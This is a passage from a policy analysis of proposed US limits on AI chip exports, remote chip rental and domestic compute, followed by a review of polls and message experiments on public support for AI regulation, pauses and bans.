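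BIS would have to send two congressional committees any proposed licence for a covered chip at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support China's military or intelligence services, that the sale would not leave American customers short of chips, and that it would not harm America's lead in installed processing power. A strict reading of the last condition would rule out almost any large sale, since every chip shipped to China narrows the lead. An administration that wanted to sell could argue that the effect is too small to matter.

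The April text also cancels existing licences and requires BIS to refuse new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department delivers an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It sets no deadline for this, so a near-total embargo could continue indefinitely if the department never finished the strategy.

Congress would have more formal power under the House version, which copies the process used since 1976 for arms sales. According to FDD Action (2026), a group that endorsed the bill, Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. But a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and the president's own Commerce Department would have proposed the licence. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and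 the Senate failed to override him. The review is more useful as a source of information, because legislators would learn who was buying before the chips left. The bill would let Congress block sales but not approve them, contrary to the activist Laura Loomer's warning, reported in Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), that a Democratic House could use it to approve sales to China.

The length of the proposed Blackwell ban is unsettled. The April text has no end date. The version added to the Senate's defence bill in July sets it at 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), down from two years in an earlier draft. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a revised version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, along with remote access to them. On 4 December, Bloomberg's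 Maggie Eastland reported that the agreed package included a ban of "at least 18 months", but congressional leaders had not yet released the text.

Eastland's account is the later one, and "at least" may mean that the ban can be extended. If Trump signs the bill this month and the ban isn't extended, its 18 months will end in June 2028, while he is still in office and his officials can license Blackwell sales. He has said he opposes letting China have Blackwell chips, but he also allowed the H200 sales that many legislators object to.

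Export licensing decisions can affect large amounts of computing power. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues reported. If all of them had been H200s, they would have equaled about half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

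### Finding out where a chip is

A licence controls the first sale, but a buyer in Malaysia can resell the chips to someone in China. The Chip Security Act is meant to make such resales easier to detect. According to Eastland, it would make Commerce require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The text Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, starts with an assessment of which mechanisms would be reliable. An earlier draft in the U.S. House (2025) also called for estimates of how easily someone could tamper with the mechanisms and what that would cost at scale.

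The best-known method of location verification relies on the speed of light. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds means the chip is no more than 100 × *t* kilometres away.

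Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. If a chip replies to a server there within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres of that server. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, would take at least 20 milliseconds because Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting its key and putting the key in a device near the server.

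A slow network can make an honest owner fail the timing check, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply, so officials still have to follow up in person. They can also skip the timing check and inspect the stock directly. If 5% of a large stock is missing, an inspector who looks for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one chip is missing.

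An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are for government audits. That weakens the claim that tracking cannot be done, but it doesn't show how well the software would work if an owner tried to fake a processor's location, a problem the 2025 draft called for officials to study.

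The same equipment could help enforce a limit on everyone. But the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad, so it would leave most of the leading American developers' chips uncounted. A location check also does not show who is using a chip or for what.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer does not need to own or smuggle a chip if it can rent one over the internet. As BIS tightened controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of America's best AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many of the data centres that bought them sold computing time to companies in China.

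It was unclear whether existing law covered remote access to chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by adding remote access to the activities covered by export law. Commerce could then require a licence for remote use from abroad that posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) that the House has passed the bill.

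BIS did not wait for it. Under the November rule, anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre needs a licence if the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or about twenty other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how this works in practice:

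- Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator cannot split a cluster between two buildings to stay under the trigger.
- Chips already installed can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.
- Sellers have to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat missing answers as a warning sign.
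- Computing used only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products or videos, is exempt if the user files a notice.

Sellers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Sales to buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files a monthly report listing the parties, product, quantity and total processing performance (TPP) for each shipment.

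At the training speeds used earlier, 758 H100s would do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, roughly an eighth of GPT-4's total. No Chinese company could train a 2026 frontier model that way. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, which impressed American developers at the end of 2024, with only slightly more computation. Judging by its published size and training data, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which 758 H100s could do in a little over four months. The trigger therefore blocks very large runs but leaves Chinese companies room to train useful models and serve customers.

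The rule's weak point is its legal basis. BIS now argues that the 2023 controls already prohibited this kind of renting, but a company that challenges the rule can quote the bureau's earlier advice against it. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed new authority. The remote-access provisions in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the White House helped write according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), may provide some of that authority.

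The November rule also formally cancelled President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. That rule sorted countries into tiers and aimed to regulate the spread of large chip clusters and the most advanced models worldwide, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It was meant to protect America's lead, but it was the closest the United States has come to rules on how much computing power friendly countries could acquire.

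### Chipmaking tools and American buyers

Denying China American chips does less if China can make its own. The MATCH Act therefore targets chipmaking tools, mainly those made by ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and the administration would then apply US controls to foreign companies' sales. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the agreed text lets them do so with American permission. These machines need constant maintenance, so how much China's existing factories produce could depend on whether the US grants that permission.

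This measure helps people who want a worldwide limit more than the other two in the defence package do, although its sponsors do not plan one. If China builds an independent supply of chips, a later agreement would need China's cooperation at every stage.

The GAIN AI Act would have required US chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under an arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Congress left it out of the 2025 defence act after Nvidia lobbied against it. Senator Jim Banks's office says its main ideas survive in the January 2026 rule that allowed H200 sales, which ties sales in China to sales in the United States. Giving American laboratories priority for chips does not help campaigners who want less frontier training.

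The U.S. House's *SCALE Act* (2026), a discussion draft by Representative John Moolenaar, would replace fixed thresholds with moving ones. Sellers could export chips up to 110% as powerful as the best Chinese chip in mass production. That chip would count only if enough were available to meet at least a quarter of demand from China and the other listed countries, so a chip made in small numbers would not raise the limit. BIS would also presumptively refuse any sale that took those countries' total AI hardware, including chips they make or rent, above 5% of America's.

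This is the only one of the bills that caps a total quantity of computing power, but the cap is a ratio to America's stock, so if America doubled its stock, China's allowance would double too. The draft also allows some sales in order to crowd out Chinese chipmakers. Supporters of stricter bans expect China to build its own industry whatever America sells it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would have officials assess whether China would cut back its own production if it could buy American chips.

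### Limits on every buyer

Export law does not cover a sale from California to Texas, so a limit on all buyers would need a new statute. The simplest version is a register in which the chipmaker records the owner and address for each large sale, the owner reports any resale, and a regulator totals each owner's chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, did part of this by requiring anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report it and its location. The monthly reports under the November rule already contain most of the information a register would need for shipments to five countries.

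Cloud companies would also have to identify their customers, because a developer barred from buying chips could otherwise rent them. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs, but it never finished the rule. It would not be hard for a provider to apply a similar rule to large domestic customers. Renting the 2,900 H100s needed for a run of 10^25 operations in 100 days costs about $209,000 a day at $3 per chip-hour, and a provider normally knows who is paying that much. But it would not know if the same customer was also renting from nine competitors, so providers would have to report to one office that could add up each customer's rentals.

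A cap goes further and forbids large clusters unless inspectors can monitor them. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested that nobody should hold more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s would do about 10^23 operations in a year and take about a century to reach 10^25. Yudkowsky and Soares set the cap low to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms.

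Senator Bernie Sanders's March 2026 bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI work. At the power use of OpenAI's fleet, 20 megawatts supports about 18,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^25 operations in a little over two weeks.

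The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the government would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains, and policies would have to prevent AI from displacing them. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and would have to create union jobs and have the consent of local communities. These conditions would appeal to a wide range of voters, but most have nothing to do with whether a frontier model is safe. A dispute over wages could keep the moratorium in place after the safety questions were settled, or Congress could tire of it and repeal the whole law without settling them.

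S. 4214 would slow growth, but developers could keep training on the chips they already have. The bill also leaves "upgrading" undefined, which matters because replacing H100s with B200s more than doubles the processing performance of each chip. The energy secretary could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, and would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water, energy, emissions, noise and wages. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the size of training runs.

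The export half of the bill bans sales of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the moratorium. The United States would not have such laws when the ban took effect, and almost certainly no other country has the full set, so exports would stop to Britain and Japan as well as China. Because the bill also halts building at home, American chip designers would have very few places to send new AI chips. Chinese chipmakers could take some of their customers, which is one reason a worldwide limit would also need controls on chipmaking tools.

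Sanders introduced S. 4214 without cosponsors, and federal policy has since moved the other way. On 3 December Trump signed a bipartisan law to speed up approval of energy and infrastructure projects, which the White House expects to allow more data centres. The law also addresses one of Sanders's concerns by requiring new data centres to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand or supply their own power, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

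### Objections from liberty and practicality

An advanced chip such as the H100 can train a language model, forecast the weather or simulate how a drug binds to a protein, so a law that restricts the chip restricts all of these uses. Legislators usually respond with exemptions, but exemptions can be abused. A cluster that recommends videos one week can train a language model the next, and the November rule relies on a filing in which the user says it won't. Registration handles this problem better than a ban on sales. A weather service with 20,000 chips could register them and continue its work, and the regulator would contact it again only if it started a large training run.

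Many people also object to officials deciding how much computing power a private citizen may own. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires state and local restrictions on owning or using computers for lawful purposes to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A federal law could override it, but opponents would raise the same objection in Congress and in court. Supporters of limits reply that the limits are meant for industrial equipment, and the AI OVERWATCH Act leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centres, however fast they are.

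That reply is convincing for a high limit. Nobody has 2,900 H100s at home, so a register of large clusters would affect few people. It is much weaker for a cap of eight chips. Measured by TPP, 24 gaming cards equal eight H100s, and a hobbyist or a small film studio might own that many. A law could exempt gaming cards, since they lack fast connections to one another and are therefore worse for training large models. But an exemption would give researchers a reason to learn how to train on them.

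Enforcement is harder when the limit is as low as eight H100s, which draw about 10 kilowatts, too little to stand out on an electricity grid. A regulator would have to depend on sales records and tracking, and millions of chips already in use have neither. A limit that has to fall as algorithms improve would eventually cover universities and small businesses too, so someone who accepts a high limit has good reason to ask how far the law lets officials lower it.

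Critics also fear that a chip that reports its location could report what its owner is doing, or be switched off remotely. In 2025, after American legislators had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20. Foreign customers may prefer chips without tracking. A timed reply reveals much less than critics fear, because it only places the chip within a few hundred kilometres and shows nothing about the work it is doing. Enforcing a limit on training, however, would require inspectors to know something about that work, and no bill in the defence package provides for that.

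## Measuring what the public supports

Campaigners for and against limits on AI can both cite polls that favor their side. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which includes both a pause and a ban. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Three months earlier the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls regularly on AI, had asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems. According to its *AI Toplines* (2026), 66% chose standards and 21% chose a ban.

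### Two ways to ask about a ban

Data for Progress asked voters whether they would support or oppose a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently. The poll offered no alternative, so most people probably compared the proposal with the present situation, in which the United States has very few federal rules on AI. A yes means that someone would rather have the proposal than nothing, but that person might still prefer a milder one.

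The AI Policy Institute used a forced-choice question, asking people to pick between a "ban" and "regulatory guardrails". The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until further research had proved them safe. The guardrails would require companies to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including protections against AI evading human control or helping someone make a bioweapon. The question measures which restriction people prefer, so someone could pick the guardrails and still support Sanders and Casar's bill, whose pause would end once a regulator had written safety rules.

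The wording also favours the guardrails by describing them as preventing AI from evading human control. Most supporters of a ban want that too, but many of them doubt that anyone knows how to do it. A voter who believes the description has little reason to support stopping development as well.

The Data for Progress and AI Policy Institute results for a ban are 47 points apart, which sampling error can't explain. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error is about 98/√*n* percentage points. That gives 2.7 for Data for Progress and 3.1 for the AI Policy Institute, which reports a margin of 4.2.

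The institute asked a series of such questions. In six of them, one option included required safeguards, and it won every time. The last two rows of the table show the results for questions without such an option.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
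| Required or voluntary government review of models | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails or without | 73% | 6% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails or no new ones | 47% | 38% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No new local data centres or unregulated ones | 57% | 21% |

Voters prefer a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% prefer a ban to standards. So at least 42% of voters, two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation, don't choose it over standards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as more a refusal to leave AI unregulated than a call for prohibition, and the numbers are consistent with that.

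Which result matters more depends on the choice Congress faces. While the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar bill are both pending, the 66% to 21% result is the better guide to which kind of law voters would prefer. If lobbyists defeated every bill for standards, the 63% to 17% result would be more relevant.

The institute wrongly reported that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from a question with no option to refuse the data centre. When people could refuse, Democrats split 44% to 44% and Republicans accepted it by 54% to 29%.

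### Support for binding rules

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was highest when people chose between standards and no regulation. It was lowest for government testing for national security risks, where people were told that critics feared too much government influence over companies and slower American development. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by 59% to 23%. A bill requiring safety tests before release had 71% support, and that question also included the case against it.

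The institute has an interest in these results. After an earlier poll, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) quoted Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who called the work "our polling" and said "we need AI legislation now". The institute also overstates how balanced its questions were. It says it paired each option with the strongest objection to it, but its question about standards versus no regulation included neither an objection to standards nor a benefit of leaving companies alone.

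Polling organisations with less at stake have found similar majorities. Vigers and Lall of Gallup reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology, so any bias it had would probably favour faster development.

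Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so a person worried only about stolen bank details would have given the same answer as one worried about extinction. Its use of the word "maintain" also suggests that adequate rules already exist. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted. When it asked who should write them, 54% named the government and 53% named companies working together. People were clearer about testing, which 72% wanted independent experts to do.

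The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) measured support for something closer to a binding rule. It reported that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, and 9% opposed it.

In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% answered "too little" and 8% "too much". Among Democrats, 80% answered "too little", compared with 58% of Republicans. Annenberg recruits its panel by random sampling, while the AI Policy Institute used opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer and may differ from other voters in ways that weighting doesn't fix.

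The evidence therefore supports the claim that large majorities want binding rules. Pollsters have found these majorities in both parties, with random and opt-in samples, and with and without presenting opposing arguments. But the claim is about rules in general, and a law that never stopped a training run could satisfy most of these people.

### Support for a pause or a ban

Data for Progress's 68% is close to the result of an earlier question with the same structure. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reported that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. Verasight first told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which may have raised support, and offered them no alternative.

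Support for a pause was lower in a poll that included an argument for continuing development. Public First, a London research company polling for Politico, interviewed 2,064 American adults between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. According to the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), respondents chose between the view that AI was already advanced enough and further improvement should wait, and the view that work on more powerful models should continue because they would bring humanity great benefits. Naming a benefit probably explains part of the 20-point drop from Data for Progress's result, although Public First also surveyed all adults and left out the ban on superintelligence.

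Support for stopping AI development falls again when people can choose to slow it down instead. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in the same month, found that most people wanted to slow AI and very few wanted to stop it completely. Stopping "completely" is stronger than Quinnipiac's "until someone could evaluate its safety", so some of Quinnipiac's 30% might not have chosen the CBS option.

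| Pollster | Proposal | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Pause and superintelligence ban | None | 68% |
| Verasight | Pause on AI that outperforms humans | None | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban on more powerful AI until proved safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Public First | Pause on more powerful AI | Continue, for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until someone can evaluate safety | Three other speeds | 30% |
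| AI Policy Institute | Ban on more powerful AI until proved safe | Safety standards | 21% |

The proposals, dates and samples differ, so the table does not precisely measure how much each alternative matters. But the third and last rows describe the same ban to likely voters in the same survey, and support differs by 42 points. About two-thirds of respondents accept a halt when the alternative is no action, while between a fifth and a third choose one when offered a milder option.

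The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported a result near the top of that range. Of 2,000 adults surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The same share wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI, and 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The institute had organised the 2023 pause letter, and it published the survey in the same month as its statement against superintelligence. The 64% also combines people who would eventually allow superhuman AI with people who never would. For expert-level AI, the survey reported the two groups separately: 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety and 17% wanted it never to be developed.

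Advocates sometimes claim more than any of these polls support. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for regulation, claims in its compilation *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". But most of the polls it lists show support for rules or a slower pace. In one of them, an Ipsos survey from March 2026, 66% wanted AI development to slow down and 76% felt people needed to keep up with its advance.

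Bans also divide the parties more than standards do. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats preferred a ban to no regulation by 73% to 11% and Republicans by 56% to 24%. Support for a ban therefore differed by 17 points, although the institute reported that the study's widest partisan gap was 11 points, on export controls.

### Agreement, question order and low knowledge

The largest majorities in the AI Policy Institute's survey came from agree-or-disagree statements. 86% agreed with a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. People tend to agree with statements they are shown, especially when they have no settled view and disagreeing takes more thought. These statements also included no drawbacks or rival policies.

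The 82% is far higher than the 21% who preferred a ban to standards, though both proposals would make developers wait for evidence of safety before building something more powerful. A person can sincerely agree with the first and reject the second, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But a campaigner who cites the 82% as support for a ban is counting many people who rejected one a few questions later. A third statement, with 84% agreement, said both that losing control of AI was a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it was addressed, so respondents who accepted only one half could not say so.

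Question order may have raised some of these figures too. Before choosing between a ban and no regulation, people had read two questions that mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and then the three statements about controlling AI. That probably made any restriction look better than none, though its effect on the choice between a ban and standards is harder to guess. The institute calls its ordering neutral, but it could test this better by asking a random half of the sample the policy questions first and comparing the answers. Experienced pollsters treat order as a source of error, and Fox News (2026) warns readers about it in its account of a May poll.

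Most people answering these questions say they don't know much about AI. In a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 34% felt they knew "just some" about it and 19% "hardly anything". The Future of Life Institute (2025) tested knowledge directly and found that just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans, and fewer knew whether it can act to avoid being shut down.

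In Data for Progress's sample, 93% gave an opinion on a bill that its sponsors had announced only the week before. Many of those people must have formed their view from the question itself. People can also worry about AI without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

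Annenberg's data show that the underlying attitudes are moderately stable, though many people changed their answers. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Opposition to nearby data centres rose from 49% to 61% in that time, while the share who thought the government had done too little on AI rose only from 65% to 68%.

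In the March survey, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Low public knowledge is a reason to distrust precise figures on support for a particular bill, but it doesn't mean support would collapse if people learned more.

### Costs and competition with China

Gallup and Quinnipiac both presented slower AI development as a drawback in their questions. Many Americans would count it as a benefit, so the phrase "even if it slows development" makes a rule more attractive to them. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of adults in an AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast, and YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll for *The Economist*.

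A harder test of support for a pause would name a benefit people expect from AI. Medical research is the obvious choice, because 57% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to help it and 16% expected harm, by far the best balance among the 13 areas in the survey. None of the questions described so far told people that a pause might delay new treatments. A fair question would also mention the risk of disaster, as supporters of a pause would argue.

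Pollsters have mentioned China more often, but have seldom asked respondents to accept a real sacrifice. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News survey in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the institute's question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could have chosen it for national security reasons. Neither question measured whether people would still want caution if it led to China taking the lead.

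Many Americans want both caution on AI and a US lead in it. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and most of CBS's respondents thought America had to develop AI faster than China. How strongly they feel about this is less certain. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, while 22% called it not too important or not important at all. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly under half rated competition with China as extremely or very important, compared with about 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control.

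The conflict is sharper among Republicans. Public First found that Trump voters favoured a pause by only 44% to 40%, and almost half said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

International agreements are also less popular than domestic rules. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards with other countries, it told people that opponents feared adversaries like China would continue without restrictions. Support was 55%, and 49% among Republicans, the lowest of its support-or-oppose questions. The opposing argument also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, so concern about China may not fully explain the lower support. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, and a campaign that leaves them out will struggle to answer the objection that only America would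 stop.

### Chip sales and data centres

There is less evidence on chip sales. The AI Policy Institute asked about export controls on AI hardware and software, aimed at China, Russia and other hostile countries. It told respondents that supporters cite national security, while critics say controls could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own industries. Overall, 64% supported the policy, including 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats, and 16% opposed it.

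The question covers software and hardware together, so it can't show how many people would support limits on chips alone. Nor does it help Congress decide between licensing an H200 and banning a Blackwell chip. It also measures support for denying technology to adversaries, which would leave American developers free to buy as many chips as they could afford. When the institute asked about priorities, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, and 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. Voters in the larger group could favour export controls and still oppose a cap on American companies.

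Polls about data centres are a poor measure of support for limits on frontier AI training or GPU sales. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Among the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered no other reasons, so the poll can't show how many opponents were worried about the AI models. An AP survey, described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, found that about 60% favoured limits on new data centres. Many of those people might accept the same chips being installed in another state with cheaper power.

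### Britain and other countries

Public First asked its pause question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain as well as the United States, surveying more than 2,000 people in each. In every country, between 45% and 51% supported a pause and between 31% and 40% supported continuing. Europeans answered much as Americans did, although their governments have very different rules.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) is a more careful study of what people want from regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,029 in Britain and 2,012 in the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals with varying features, to find out which features affect the choice. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments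 or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. This design avoids most agreement bias because people are not asked to agree or disagree with a statement.

Safety had the largest effect. Proposals that put it first won about 56% of their comparisons, against 44% for those that put innovation first. The other two features made only about a quarter as much difference. The gap between safety and innovation is much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%, partly because both proposals in each pair were forms of regulation and people were also weighing other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too weak in China to distinguish from chance.

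Lundgren and Tallberg found that British and American respondents both preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. The British also preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference, so a British campaign for a treaty would start with more public support than an American one. But the questions were about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might answer differently about a limit on training, which would restrict a model before anyone had decided what to use it for.

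## Testing which arguments change minds

A poll can show how many voters favour a pause, but not which argument would win over the rest. Researchers try to find that out with message experiments. They split a sample at random, give each group a different text or video, give a comparison group nothing, and then ask everyone the same question. Because chance alone decides who reads what, the groups are alike on average in age, party and everything else. The effect of a message is then a subtraction:

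effect = support among people who saw the message − support in the comparison group

A message can be very popular and have no effect on support for a law. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not hurt children, but reminding them of this may leave support unchanged. Asking people which argument they find convincing doesn't solve this problem, because they may pick the one that fits what they already believe.

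The result is also less precise than a single poll figure. For two groups of *n* people each, the margin of error on the difference is about 139/√*n* percentage points, or roughly 6 points for groups of 500. Questioning the same people twice helps to detect smaller effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their attitude to a political issue from 0 to 100, read a message or talked with an AI model, and then rated it again. Other researchers record what people do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded signatures on Change.org petitions as well as survey answers in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

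### Extinction and present harms

An experiment on deception in elections came closest to measuring support for a pause. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, gave 497 Americans examples of campaigns using AI to deceive voters, and gave another 497 no information. They then asked both groups whether the development, training and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Of those who had read about deception, 38% agreed, compared with 29% of the other group. With groups of that size, the true effect could be from about 3 to 15 points.

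In a second experiment with 4,451 people, the same kind of information raised support for a halt among Democrats, regardless of which party's candidates were responsible for the deception. Initially, 39% of Republicans supported a halt, compared with 28% of Democrats. But people can fake campaign material with existing models, so a law that only limited new training would do little about the harm that changed these respondents' views.

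Warnings about extinction also have a measurable effect, at least on beliefs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments testing critics' long-standing complaint that such warnings distract people from the damage AI does now. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and the rest were British. Some read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

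| What people rated | Scale | First result | Repeat, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

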